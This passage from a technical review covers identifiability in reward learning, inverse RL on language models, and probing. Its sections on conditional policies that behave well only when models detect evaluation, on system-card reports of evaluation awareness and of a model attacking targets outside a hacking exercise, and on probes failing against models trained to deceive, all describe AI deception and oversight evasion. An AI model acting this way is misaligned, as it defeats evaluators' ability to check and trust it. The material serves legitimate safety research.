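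Another test replaced the correct final answer in mathematical solutions with a wrong one and left the rest unchanged. CausalRM gave the edited solution a lower score in 86.1% of cases, and the standard model did so in 65.0%. This is better evidence than accuracy on ordinary data because the edit separates correctness from the features that usually accompany it.

### When people disagree

So far we have assumed that everyone has the same reward function. Suppose instead that half the population prefers answer A to answer B by 3 points, and the other half prefers B by 3 points. Overall, each answer wins half the time, so the Bradley–Terry model gives them equal scores, just as it would if everybody were indifferent.

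Recording who made each choice helps, but introduces another ambiguity. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) gives each annotator a trust value α, so that the probability of preferring y to y′ is σ(α[r(y) − r(y′)]). A negative α means that the annotator tends to choose the worse answer. If the annotators' comparisons overlap enough, the data determine the rewards and trust values, except that we can add a constant to all the rewards, or multiply the rewards by a constant and divide the trust values by it. The second constant can be negative, because reversing the signs of all rewards and trust values leaves every product unchanged. If one annotator chooses A over B 73% of the time and another does so 27% of the time, we can't tell from the data which of them is reliable. We need a further assumption, such as that most annotators are trustworthy, just as we had to rule out a planner that does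 everything backwards.

Another approach is to model the disagreement about each answer. In a *Gaussian reward model*, people's liking for an answer is normally distributed with mean r and standard deviation s, and the network learns both. The difference between two independent normal variables is also normal, so

P(y ≻ y′) = Φ((r − r′)/√(s² + s′²)),

where Φ is now the standard normal cumulative distribution function, not a potential. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, show that two changes leave this probability the same. One adds a constant to every mean, and the other multiplies all means and standard deviations by the same positive number. Means of 1 and 0 with standard deviations of 1 predict that 76% of people will prefer the first answer, and so do means of 10 and 0 with standard deviations of 10. As people compare only answers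 to the same prompt, both changes can differ from prompt to prompt. The comparisons therefore can't show which prompts cause the most disagreement.

### Two absolute anchors

Fang and colleagues resolve this ambiguity by adding absolute judgements. People, or models standing in for them, say whether an answer exceeds a low threshold t₁ and a high threshold t₂, such as "acceptable" and "excellent". If the shares who agree are p₁ and p₂, then

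p₁ = Φ((r − t₁)/s) and p₂ = Φ((r − t₂)/s).

Let z₁ and z₂ be the values at which Φ equals p₁ and p₂. The two equations become r − t₁ = sz₁ and r − t₂ = sz₂, and subtracting one from the other gives

s = (t₂ − t₁)/(z₁ − z₂), r = t₁ + sz₁.

With thresholds at 0 and 1, suppose 84% of people find an answer acceptable and 50% find it excellent. Then z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so r = 1 and s = 1. If 69% find it acceptable and 50% still find it excellent, r = 1 and s = 2, so the answer is equally good on average but people disagree about it more. A single threshold would give only one equation for the two unknowns, r and s.

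The solution works only if the thresholds mean the same thing for every prompt. If people expect more of an "excellent" poem than of an "excellent" recipe, scores for poems and recipes still aren't comparable. The anchors also identify r and s without any comparisons, so comparisons only make the estimates more precise.

Fang and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with known means and standard deviations, using 10,000 training examples and 20 random seeds. The model with two anchors estimated both more accurately than a Gaussian model trained on comparisons alone. It was still clearly more accurate when they corrupted 40% of the anchor labels.

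With real data, the method also improved accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. When trained on the MultiPref dataset, the Gaussian model scored 73.2% without anchors and 82.1% with anchors from another reward model. But resolving the ambiguity can't by itself explain this gain, because neither shifting nor joint scaling changes which answer has the higher mean. Much of the gain probably comes from information about answer quality in the other model's scores. If that model was trained only on comparisons, its scores also have an arbitrary constant for each prompt, and the anchors would pass these constants on.

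### Preferences that no score can represent

Disagreement can also leave no reward function that fits. Suppose three equally large groups rank three answers A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B. Two thirds of people then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Under the Bradley–Terry model, each of these shares requires a score difference of log[(2/3)/(1/3)] = log 2. But

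[r(A) − r(B)] + [r(B) − r(C)] + [r(C) − r(A)] = 0

for any scores, while the data require 3 log 2. Comparisons can therefore refute the assumption that a single score explains everyone's choices.

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, use this example to study how much detail a reward model should represent. A model that can't distinguish A from C must give them the same score, so it misses people's preference for C over A. A model that distinguishes all three answers still can't reproduce the cycle, because it gives each answer a single score. Dong et al. prove that a model's excess loss, meaning how much worse it predicts than someone who knows the true shares, is the sum of two parts. The *embedding loss* comes from treating different answers as identical, and the *agreement cost* comes from forcing the remaining preferences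 into a single score. They prove a similar result for DPO.

In the example, neither model can do better than predicting 50% for every pair. Both then have an excess loss of 0.057 per comparison of different answers, which is all embedding loss for the coarser model and all agreement cost for the more detailed one.

In experiments with synthetic data and three real datasets, richer representations reduced the embedding loss and increased the agreement cost, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate size. If a richer representation contains everything in a simpler one, a sufficiently flexible reward model can ignore the extra detail, so the lowest loss it could achieve with unlimited data can't be higher. The advantage of intermediate sizes must therefore come from something other than the extra detail itself, such as limited data, imperfect training or restrictions on the scores.

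## Objectives inferred from a language model's behaviour

Developers choose a model's reward function, but they can't tell from it what the model has learned to pursue, because several goals may have earned the same reward throughout training. The best-known example comes from a simple video game.

### Coins and walls

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, in which a character starts at the left end of a level and earns a reward only by getting past obstacles to a coin at the right end. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on such levels, where going right earned the same reward as seeking the coin. When they then moved the coin to a random accessible place, the agents still dodged the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and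 colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*, meaning that an agent keeps its abilities in new conditions but pursues a different goal from the one its designers rewarded.

An agent that runs right will sometimes hit the coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a repeat of the experiment with 100,000 training levels and 200 million time steps. The trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The trained agent didn't seek out the coin and kept moving past it, so the difference may come from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

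Including training levels that separate the two goals, reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level, largely solves the problem. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, agents became much more likely to pursue it. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to collect coins anywhere.

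Moving the coin had not shown whether the agents were simply going right or heading for the wall at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable to find out. The agent reached it 114 times, passed through each time and kept going right. Yet its *critic*, the component that estimates future reward and guides the policy's training, gave the highest value to positions just before the wall. An investigator would therefore infer different goals from the agent's actions and its value estimates.

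When training data are consistent with several goals, something other than the data determines which one an agent learns. In a maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so something in the network or the learning algorithm biased it towards colour over shape. Agents can also learn the wrong goal when the data are unambiguous. Some agents trained to find cheese in a maze still used location as a guide, even though the cheese's position varied during training within a region around the top right corner.

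### Inverse reinforcement learning for language models

Researchers have applied IRL to language models by treating the prompt as the state and the whole answer as a single action. They collect answers to the same prompts from a model before and after training, and assume the answer from after training is always preferred. They can then use the Bradley–Terry model to fit a reward function, as they would with human comparisons.

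Suppose a and b are answers to the same prompt, one from the original model π_B and one from the trained model π_E. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a is the trained model's answer is

σ(log[π_E(a)/π_B(a)] − log[π_E(b)/π_B(b)]).

With unlimited data and a flexible enough reward function, the best-fitting score is therefore log(π_E/π_B), plus an arbitrary constant for each prompt. If training reached the exact optimum of a reward minus a penalty for departing from π_B, the equation behind DPO shows that this score matches that reward, except for its scale and the constant for each prompt.

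But every trained model has such a ratio, including one that has learned the equivalent of going right. The score describes how training changed the model's answers to these prompts. Treating it as an objective that the model will pursue elsewhere requires a further assumption.

### A distribution over rewards

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, look for a range of plausible rewards instead of a single best fit. They trained six language models, with 70 million to about a billion parameters, to continue prompts without toxic language. A toxicity classifier supplied the reward, so they knew the true reward in advance.

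The inferred reward is θ·φ(o), where φ(o) is a list of numbers summarizing the answer o and θ is a list of weights. The method starts with a normal distribution centred on zero for each weight. It then uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of weights that predict which answer came from the trained model. Bou and colleagues split the data into five rounds and used the result of each round as the starting point for the next. They measured the remaining ambiguity by the log-determinant of the weights' covariance matrix, which falls as the distribution's volume shrinks. The log-determinant fell in every round for the largest model.

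This doesn't show that the data can single out one reward. Take the earlier reward w₁q + w₂l, where quality q and length l agree in every answer. Suppose both weights start with a variance of 1, and the data measure w₁ + w₂ with an error variance of 1/99. The log-determinant falls from 0 to −5.3 because the distribution narrows along w₁ + w₂, which reduces its volume. The variance of w₁ − w₂ stays at 2, however, and more data of this kind will not reduce it.

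Bou and colleagues' approximation can also understate the remaining ambiguity, because it treats the weights as independent. In this example, the best approximation with independent weights gives each weight a variance of 0.01, so the variance of w₁ − w₂ is 0.02, a hundredth of the true value.

Bou and colleagues also checked whether the method is less certain about unfamiliar texts. The variance of the inferred reward correlated at 0.989 with a text's distance from the training data. Much of this correlation probably follows from the form of the model. With independent weights, the variance is Σσᵢ²φᵢ², which grows as the features move away from their average, whatever the true reward is.

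Their most informative test was to retrain the original model using the inferred reward. With the reward from the first round, the model avoided toxic words by drifting off topic, repeating itself and breaking off abruptly. With rewards from later rounds, it wrote coherent text and became about as non-toxic as a model trained on the real classifier. Retraining pushes a model towards answers that weren't in the original data, so it can expose differences between rewards that fit those data equally well. However, retraining can't distinguish rewards that lead to the same behaviour on the prompts used for retraining and testing.

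### Concentrating on hard pairs

*Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025) gives extra weight to pairs that the inferred reward gets wrong or scores almost equally. The method adds a second component to the reward, trained only on these "failures", and requires a larger gap between the two scores. One version finds failures using known toxicity labels, while the other picks the pairs with the smallest or most negative gaps, which requires no labels.

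The paper proves that the stricter requirement shrinks the set of acceptable rewards, since any weights that satisfy the stricter inequality also satisfy the original one. But if some weights give every preferred answer a lead of at least M, and the stricter requirement demands a lead of M′ for the failures, then multiplying all the weights by M′/M satisfies it without changing how the reward ranks any answers. The stricter requirement therefore rules out some scales but no rankings. Any gain must come from how the extra emphasis on failures interacts with limited data and with penalties on large weights.

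Patel and colleagues compared the versions on a model with 410 million parameters, using two standard IRL methods. AUC measures how well the scores separate the two kinds of text, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect separation. The last column gives the distance from the true reward after removing differences of scale and shift, so lower is better:

| Method | AUC | Distance from true reward |
|---|---|---|
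| Standard, maximum margin | 0.894 | 0.686 |
| Standard, maximum entropy | 0.885 | 0.709 |
| Failures found with labels, maximum margin | 0.904 | 0.669 |
| Failures found with labels, maximum entropy | 0.909 | 0.628 |
| Failures found without labels, maximum margin | 0.898 | 0.850 |
| Failures found without labels, maximum entropy | 0.922 | 0.822 |

In these figures, the version without labels has the best AUC but the worst distances from the true reward, although Patel and colleagues write that it comes closest. This is possibly because some pairs really are nearly tied, and forcing their scores apart distorts the reward. They acknowledge that their method may mistake such ties for errors.

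They also retrained a 360-million-parameter model. Its toxicity fell to about 6% with a failure-aware reward, 9% with a standard one and 4% with the true reward. The failure-aware reward is a practical improvement, but an auditor who wants to know a model's objective needs the label-free version, because the labels already reveal what the training rewarded.

### What a linear reward assumes

Both papers describe the reward as a linear function of a frozen *embedding*, a summary of the text that an existing network produces and that stays fixed during fitting. In their experiments, Patel and colleagues put a small two-layer network on top of the embedding, while Bou and colleagues use a purely linear reward.

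A reward computed from an embedding, linear or not, can't depend on anything the embedding leaves out. A linear reward must also add up a separate contribution from each feature. Suppose text should lose a point for swearing unless the swearing is quoted, and the embedding has one feature for swearing and one for quotation. Clean text earns 0 whether or not it is a quotation, so the quotation feature must have a weight of zero. The linear reward then penalizes quoted swearing as much as unquoted swearing. Adding a feature for quoted swearing would fix this, but an auditor has to know that such a feature is needed.

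These restrictions are identifying assumptions, and they can produce a confident but wrong answer by excluding the true reward. Bou and colleagues call the linear form restrictive for complex behaviour and note that weak embeddings can hinder identification.

Their reward also depends only on the answer, so the same answer gets the same score after every prompt. Such a reward cannot describe a model whose objective is to refuse a request when the prompt contains signs of a test and to comply otherwise.

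### Policies that agree under evaluation

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, analyses what an evaluator can learn about models of this kind. Let z be any signal available to the model that is correlated with being evaluated, such as the wording of the instructions. The model's policy π(a|h, z) gives the probability of response a after conversation h. The theorem makes three assumptions:

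- The evaluator observes behaviour in only a finite set of conversations.
- The possible policies include some that depend on z.
- Two of the possible policies agree throughout the evaluation but differ elsewhere.

No test based on the observed behaviour can then distinguish these two policies. The probability of any transcript is the product of the evaluator's and the model's probabilities at each step, averaged over z. Every factor is the same under both policies, so every transcript is equally probable under both.

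The conclusion follows almost directly from the third assumption. It would also hold for a policy that ignored z and misbehaved only on one untested question. Including z shows how policies can differ systematically and why more tests may not help. If every new question comes with the same signs of a test, the two policies will agree on all of them.

Santos-Grueiro simulated agents crossing a grid containing lava. Guardrails always appeared during evaluation but only half the time in deployment. One agent always avoided the lava, and the other took a risky shortcut when it saw few guardrails. Over 100,000 runs each, the agents failed at nearly the same rate under evaluation (0.009% and 0.008%), but in deployment the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.4%.

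Removing signs of a test limits how much a model's behaviour can differ between evaluation and deployment. If I is the information, in nats, that the model's observations give about whether it is being evaluated, the probability of any action can differ between the two by at most √(2I). For I = 0.02, the limit is 20 percentage points. I includes information from everything the model sees, including the tasks, so the limit gives little reassurance unless the test tasks resemble real ones.

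Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter language model to output a "refuse" label when its instructions mentioned an evaluation and a "comply" label when they mentioned deployment. The model gave the right label for every new prompt whose instructions had the same wording as in training. When the instructions were paraphrased, it gave the right label in only 459 of 2,880 cases and neither label in about two thirds of them. It had apparently learned to respond to particular phrases rather than to recognize evaluations in general.

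Santos-Grueiro argues that because this training was easy, a bias towards simple policies can't be relied on to exclude conditional ones. But the training data explicitly rewarded the switch, so the experiment shows that a language model can have a conditional policy, not how often ordinary training produces one.

### Signs of evaluation awareness in current models

Developers now report how often their models mention being tested in their *chain of thought*, the reasoning they write before answering. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a simulation in which models continued 54,218 real coding tasks from the company's own staff. It also has results from Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that tested the model for deception and sabotage:

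| Setting | Model | Runs with signs of evaluation awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Original coding traffic | Several models | 0.76% |
| Simulated coding tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8% |
| Simulated coding tasks | GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% |
| Apollo's tests, very high reasoning effort | GPT-5.5 | 27.7% |
| Apollo's tests, very high reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra | 41.1% |
| Apollo's tests, maximum reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra | 50.6% |

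Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment, because the model showed so much awareness of being tested and Apollo had only a few days to test it.

A model that mentions a test doesn't necessarily act differently because of it. In the coding simulation, Astra's actions received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, 53% fewer than the 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI counted only the tasks in which neither model mentioned an evaluation, the reduction was about 57%. Astra's better result therefore isn't explained by the tasks in which a model mentioned being evaluated, though Astra could still have behaved better because it recognised tests without saying so.

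Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly. It often considered that the environment might be simulated. If it attacked only when it had correctly recognized a simulation, the results would be weaker evidence of how it behaves in real systems. But the institute notes that in earlier security incidents, other developers' models wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before going out of bounds.

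A model's written reasoning is an incomplete measure of its evaluation awareness. Anthropic found significant rates of such awareness in its Mythos 5 model and reported that the model doesn't always verbalise it. Santos-Grueiro suggests also examining a model's activations, since two policies that give the same answers under evaluation may compute them differently.

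## What a probe has learned to read

Researchers often study a model by training a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts a property of the input from the model's activations. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain something that predicts the labels, but not which property that is or whether the network uses it.

### Training a linear probe

To build a truth probe, a researcher runs true and false statements through the model and records the activations h at one layer, typically a few thousand numbers per statement. A *linear probe* gives each statement the score w·h + b, where w is a list of weights and b a constant. Logistic regression treats σ(w·h + b) as the probability that the statement is true and adjusts w and b to make the correct labels as probable as possible, usually with a penalty on large weights. A simpler method sets w to the average activation for true statements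 minus the average for false ones. Bajwa and Poesio (2026) compare the two methods in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* and find that the direction that best detects a behaviour need not be the best for steering the model.

They measure success by AUROC (the AUC of the previous section), the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Chance is 0.5, and 0 means the probe ranks every pair backwards.

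The training scores don't determine w. If some vector u satisfies u·h = 0 for every training statement, adding u to w leaves all those scores unchanged. With 350 statements and 4,000 numbers per activation, such vectors form a space of at least 3,650 dimensions. The penalty selects the smallest of the weight vectors that give the same training scores, but nothing in the data makes the smallest one correct, and the others can give new statements different scores.

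### Control tasks

Suppose a probe labels words with their parts of speech. The activations may represent parts of speech, or they may represent only which word is present, while the probe memorizes each word's usual part of speech. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can memorize. They gave every word one of 45 tags at random and kept that tag wherever the word appeared, so "run" might always count as an adverb. No rule of grammar predicts these tags, so a probe must memorize them word by word. They called this a *control task* and defined a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

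Hewitt and Liang tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018:

| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network beats the linear probe by only 0.1 points on the real task, but it memorizes far better, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change the comparison between layers. Linear probes were less accurate on the second layer than on the first (96.6% versus 97.2%) but more selective (31.4 versus 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may simply make each word easier to identify.

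*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether success on random labels must come from the probe alone. Activations that identify each word already contain all the information the control task requires, so a high control score may partly reflect how accessible that information is. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) counts the bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations, including the bits needed to describe the probe. This penalizes memorization without requiring the researcher to tune the probe's size first.

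Both approaches address how much the probe itself computes, but neither helps when the activations represent two real properties that agree on every training example, because even a very simple probe could then be reading either one.

### Two reporters with the same training loss

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with a thought experiment in which an AI guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, then carries out one whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some sequences might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the footage correctly in those cases, the AI must somehow represent the tampering, even though the footage doesn't show it.

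The developers therefore add a *reporter*, a part of the network that uses the AI's internal computations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?". They train it on simple cases where people are confident of the answer, and hope it will also answer correctly in harder ones. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The *direct translator* converts what the AI has inferred about the vault into human terms. For example, the AI might represent what is at each point in space, and the translator would search those points for the diamond. The *human simulator* instead works out what a person would believe after seeing the footage and the actions.

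If people label all the simple cases correctly, the two reporters give the same answers in training and have the same loss. But when someone tampers with the camera in a way people can't detect, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe. Adding more simple cases would not separate them. If people mislabel 1% of the cases, the human simulator reproduces those mistakes and so fits the data better than the direct translator.

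Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that training would produce the direct translator, since the AI already understands the situation. But they want a method that works even in the worst case, so they count a training strategy as a failure if they can describe a plausible situation in which it produces the human simulator. Their argument doesn't show how often training would produce the human simulator.

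### Contrast-consistent search

A method that uses no human labels can't learn to copy human mistakes. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find truth in a model's activations from its logical structure alone. Their method, *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), turns each yes-or-no question into two statements. "Are cats mammals?" becomes one text that ends in "Yes" and another that ends in "No". CCS subtracts the average activation of each group, so that the probe can't simply detect the last word. The probe then gives the two texts probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true, and training minimizes the sum of two losses:

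consistency: [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²

confidence: min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always answers 0.5 meets this condition, but its confidence loss is 0.25. A probe that always answers 0 has a confidence loss of zero, but its consistency loss is 1. Both losses are zero only if one probability is 0 and the other is 1.

CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly, averaged over five models and ten datasets. The models' own answers were right 67.2% of the time after a correction for bias towards one option, and probes trained with labels reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by putting wrongly answered questions in the prompt. This cut one model's own accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%, which suggests that CCS was not just copying the model's output.

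It was clear from the start that CCS doesn't determine which of its two answers means "yes", because swapping p⁺ and p⁻ leaves both losses unchanged. In their evaluations, Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the ambiguity is much larger. Let h be any rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, such as whether the question contains an even number of letters. Set p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. Then

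consistency: [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = (h − h)² = 0

confidence: min(h, 1 − h)² = 0, since either h or 1 − h is 0.

Neither loss can be negative, so this rule scores as well as the true answers. For n different questions there are 2ⁿ such rules, all with a loss of zero.

The proof allows the probe to be any function of the question. A linear probe may be unable to compute some of these rules, and the proof doesn't show which rule training will find. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. The task was to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, and each prompt ended with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. CCS had classified the original reviews well, but with the added words its accuracy fell to 50%, which is chance. Many of the 50 CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, separated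 "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. Two other unsupervised methods also found the added words. Probes trained with labels still worked, so the activations still contained the information about the reviews.

In a less artificial version, the prompt included a sentence such as "Alice thinks it is positive", and the probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. But as Farquhar and colleagues point out, a probe that only checked whether "positive" or "negative" appeared twice in the text would have produced the same results. The experiment shows that the probes had not found the right property, but not which property they had found.

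Newer methods have the same weakness. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues tested several on Llama 3.1 models, along with probes trained on easy labelled questions, the strategy from the diamond example. No method worked reliably when the data contained a property more prominent than truth. On political statements, most methods picked up whether the speaker leaned left or right, even when the prompt asked about factual accuracy. Combining easy labelled questions with unsupervised training helped only partly.

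### Truth and the prescribed answer

Even correct labels can leave it unclear what a probe has learned if they come from the wrong situations. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that an ambiguity in the training labels can make a truth probe score below chance when a model deceives. Several researchers have reported such scores, which could also be taken as evidence that the model has learned to hide the truth or has stopped representing it.

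In Jayabahu's game, the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. The model should tell an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite. It answers with one of two letters, and the prompt redefines which letter stands for which bit on every trial. If the bit is 1, K stands for 1 and L stands for 0, the labels are:

| | Ally | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| True bit | 1 | 1 |
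| Prescribed answer | 1 | 0 |
| Prescribed letter | K | L |

On ally trials, where the model is expected to be honest, the true bit always matches the prescribed answer. A truth probe trained only on these trials would therefore be identical to a probe trained to read the prescribed answer, because both would use the same activations and labels. Jayabahu calls this complete agreement between candidate labels *perfect aliasing*.

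On rival trials the true bit and the prescribed answer are always opposite, so the probe's AUROCs for the two must sum to 1. Suppose two rival trials with a true bit of 1 score 0.2 and 0.6, and two with a true bit of 0 score 0.5 and 0.9. The true 1 scores higher in only one of the four pairs, 0.6 against 0.5, so the AUROC for truth is 1/4. Using the prescribed answer flips every label, which puts the other three pairs in the right order and gives an AUROC of 3/4. A truth probe that scores below chance on rival trials therefore predicts the prescribed answer better than chance.

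Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, until it lied on every rival trial in the evaluation. Over three training runs of the model, final-layer probes trained on ally trials had an average AUROC for truth of 0.006 on rival trials. Probes trained on both ally and rival trials, with the true bit as the label, scored 1.000 on the same activations in all three runs, so a linear probe could still read the true bit.

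Reversing the ally-trained probe would also give a high score on rivals, but its predictions for allies would be reversed. The mixed training set requires one probe that works on both. No weighted sum of the prescribed answer and the user's role can do this, because a higher prescribed answer would have to raise the probe's output for allies and lower it for rivals.

Perfect aliasing does not determine which property an ally-trained probe will track. When Jayabahu trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on the game, both learned to be honest with allies but to give every rival the same bit. Their ally-trained probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 for truth on rival trials, so they were much closer to truth probes. The layer also matters, since ally-trained probes in Gemma read the true bit correctly at earlier layers and reversed it only at later ones. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language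 Models* (2023) found a similar pattern in models trained to answer falsely in some contexts. In those contexts, probes on middle layers usually gave the correct answer, while probes on later layers sometimes matched the model's output.

The reversed probe may read the answer Gemma was about to give rather than the prescribed answer. Gemma followed the rules of the game almost perfectly, so the two were nearly always the same. Trials on which Gemma made a mistake could show which one the probe reads, but Jayabahu doesn't report that comparison.

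### Two probes that pass the same test

A second experiment needed no special training of the model. Jayabahu told Llama-3.1-8B to lie to rivals, using 15 differently worded instructions, and trained a probe on ally trials under one of them. Jayabahu then applied this probe unchanged to the other 14 wordings and also trained a new probe for each. Under the most forceful wording, both the fixed probe and the new one classified every held-out ally trial correctly. On rival trials, the fixed probe had an AUROC for truth of 0.986, while the new probe's was 0.080.

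Testing a probe on new examples of the kind it was trained on therefore can't reveal the problem. Across all 14 wordings, the probes trained separately for each wording scored from 0.080 to 1.000, while the fixed probe scored from 0.875 to 1.000. A researcher who trained a new probe each time might conclude that some instructions make the model hide the truth, when much of the difference comes from the probes.

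Training a new probe sometimes works better than keeping one fixed. Jayabahu also tried a version of the game in which the prompt doesn't state the bit and the model has to work it out, for example by comparing the lengths of two queues. Probes carried over from the original game scored as low as 0.282 there, while newly trained ones reached 1.000.

### How far mixed training helps

The probes that scored 0.006 and 1.000 differed in more than their labels. The mixed probes had 700 training examples and the ally-trained ones about 350, and only the mixed probes were trained on rival trials. Jayabahu didn't compare training sets of equal size, so the experiment shows that the true bit is recoverable but not how much of the improvement comes from separating the labels. Someone monitoring a model that has never been caught lying may also have no labelled lies to train on.

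The prompt states the bit, so the probe may be reading a retained copy of the prompt instead of anything the model has concluded. In the queue version, a mixed probe could read a stated bit by layer 4 of Gemma. When the model had to work the bit out, the probe stayed at chance until after layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, a delay that is hard to explain by copying from the prompt. But no model in the queue version learned from rewards to deceive rivals, so that version doesn't reproduce the main result.

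Mixed training rules out the possibility that the probe reads the prescribed answer, but it doesn't identify a unique truth direction, because any other property that matches the true bit for both allies and rivals would fit equally well.

The same kind of ambiguity arises without an artificial game. A language model's answer is usually correct if the model judges it correct. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, collected cases where the model's judgement was wrong. Probes trained to detect correct answers often ranked wrong answers that the model endorsed above right answers that it rejected. Such a probe can still work well on a new dataset because correctness and the model's judgement usually agree there too.

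Poor performance on new data doesn't show that the information is missing, either. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a deception probe on role-playing scenarios and tested it on three other datasets, where its AUROC was between 0.606 and 0.874. Probes trained on those datasets reached between 0.869 and 0.950. Yoo and Skapars then had a language model describe the main directions of variation in the role-playing data and keep those that seemed likely to matter in other settings. Restricting the probe to these directions raised its AUROC from 0.706 to 0.881 on one dataset but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on another. Choosing the directions required no labels from the new datasets, but it relied on the identifying assumption that a direction with a more general description is more likely to track deception.

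### Information the model uses

A probe can read the right property from activations that have no influence on the model's answers. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested this on an instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B. They told the model to answer deceptively and asked it whether factual statements were true or false. An existing truth probe separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98.

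To find out which parts of the activations mattered, they used a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that approximates each activation as a sum of a few *features* from a large dictionary, here of 16,384. If feature i has direction dᵢ and strength fᵢ, the probe's score is approximately

w·h ≈ Σ fᵢ(w·dᵢ).

Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features by the size of w·dᵢ, which measures how strongly the probe responds to each one. They also ranked them by how sharply the model's preference for "True" over "False" responds to a small change in fᵢ. The two top-100 lists had only 12 features in common, though chance would give fewer than one. They then removed groups of features by subtracting fᵢdᵢ from the activations, and counted how often the model's answer flipped:

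| Features removed | Main test | Average of five repeats | Held-out statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| High on both lists | 13–27% | 10.5% | 12.2% |
| High on the probe's list only | 6% | 5.9% | 8.5% |
| Random | 1% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

Removing 54 shared features produced the 27%, and removing 16 produced the 13%. Removing features that were only on the probe's list changed the probe's score much more than removing shared ones did, but changed the model's answers less. The three groups ranked in the same order in every test, though the gap between the first two was under four points on held-out statements.

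Flipping the model's answers did not make it honest. In one test on 800 statements, 86 of the 90 flipped answers went from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%.

Removing the probe's whole direction flipped 18.1% of answers, so the direction does affect behaviour. But the probe's weights were a poor guide to which features matter, because they don't reflect how active a feature is, and a large weight on a rarely active feature has little effect. Removing 16 features that Tiwari and colleagues chose by both weight and activity flipped 17.6% of answers, while removing the 16 with the largest weights flipped 6.1%.

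For some probes, the list of important features depends on a training setting. Tiwari and colleagues trained logistic probes with different penalties on large weights, and all were at least 98% accurate on the training data. But as the penalty grew, the number of features that a probe's top 30 by weight shared with the unpenalized probe's top 30 fell from 23 to 18 to 4. They used a truth probe with no such setting, which makes its weights definite but doesn't show that they are the right ones.

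These results come from one layer of one model. A low flip rate also doesn't prove that the model ignores a feature, because the model may rely on another feature that carries the same information when the first is removed.

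## Directions that differ but have the same effect

Interpretability researchers often treat a direction in activation space as a model's representation of a concept, and compare concepts by the angles between their directions. They also add *steering vectors* to the activations to push the output towards, say, politeness. But networks can make identical predictions even when the angles between their directions differ, and different steering vectors can have the same effect on a single network.

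### The same predictions in different coordinates

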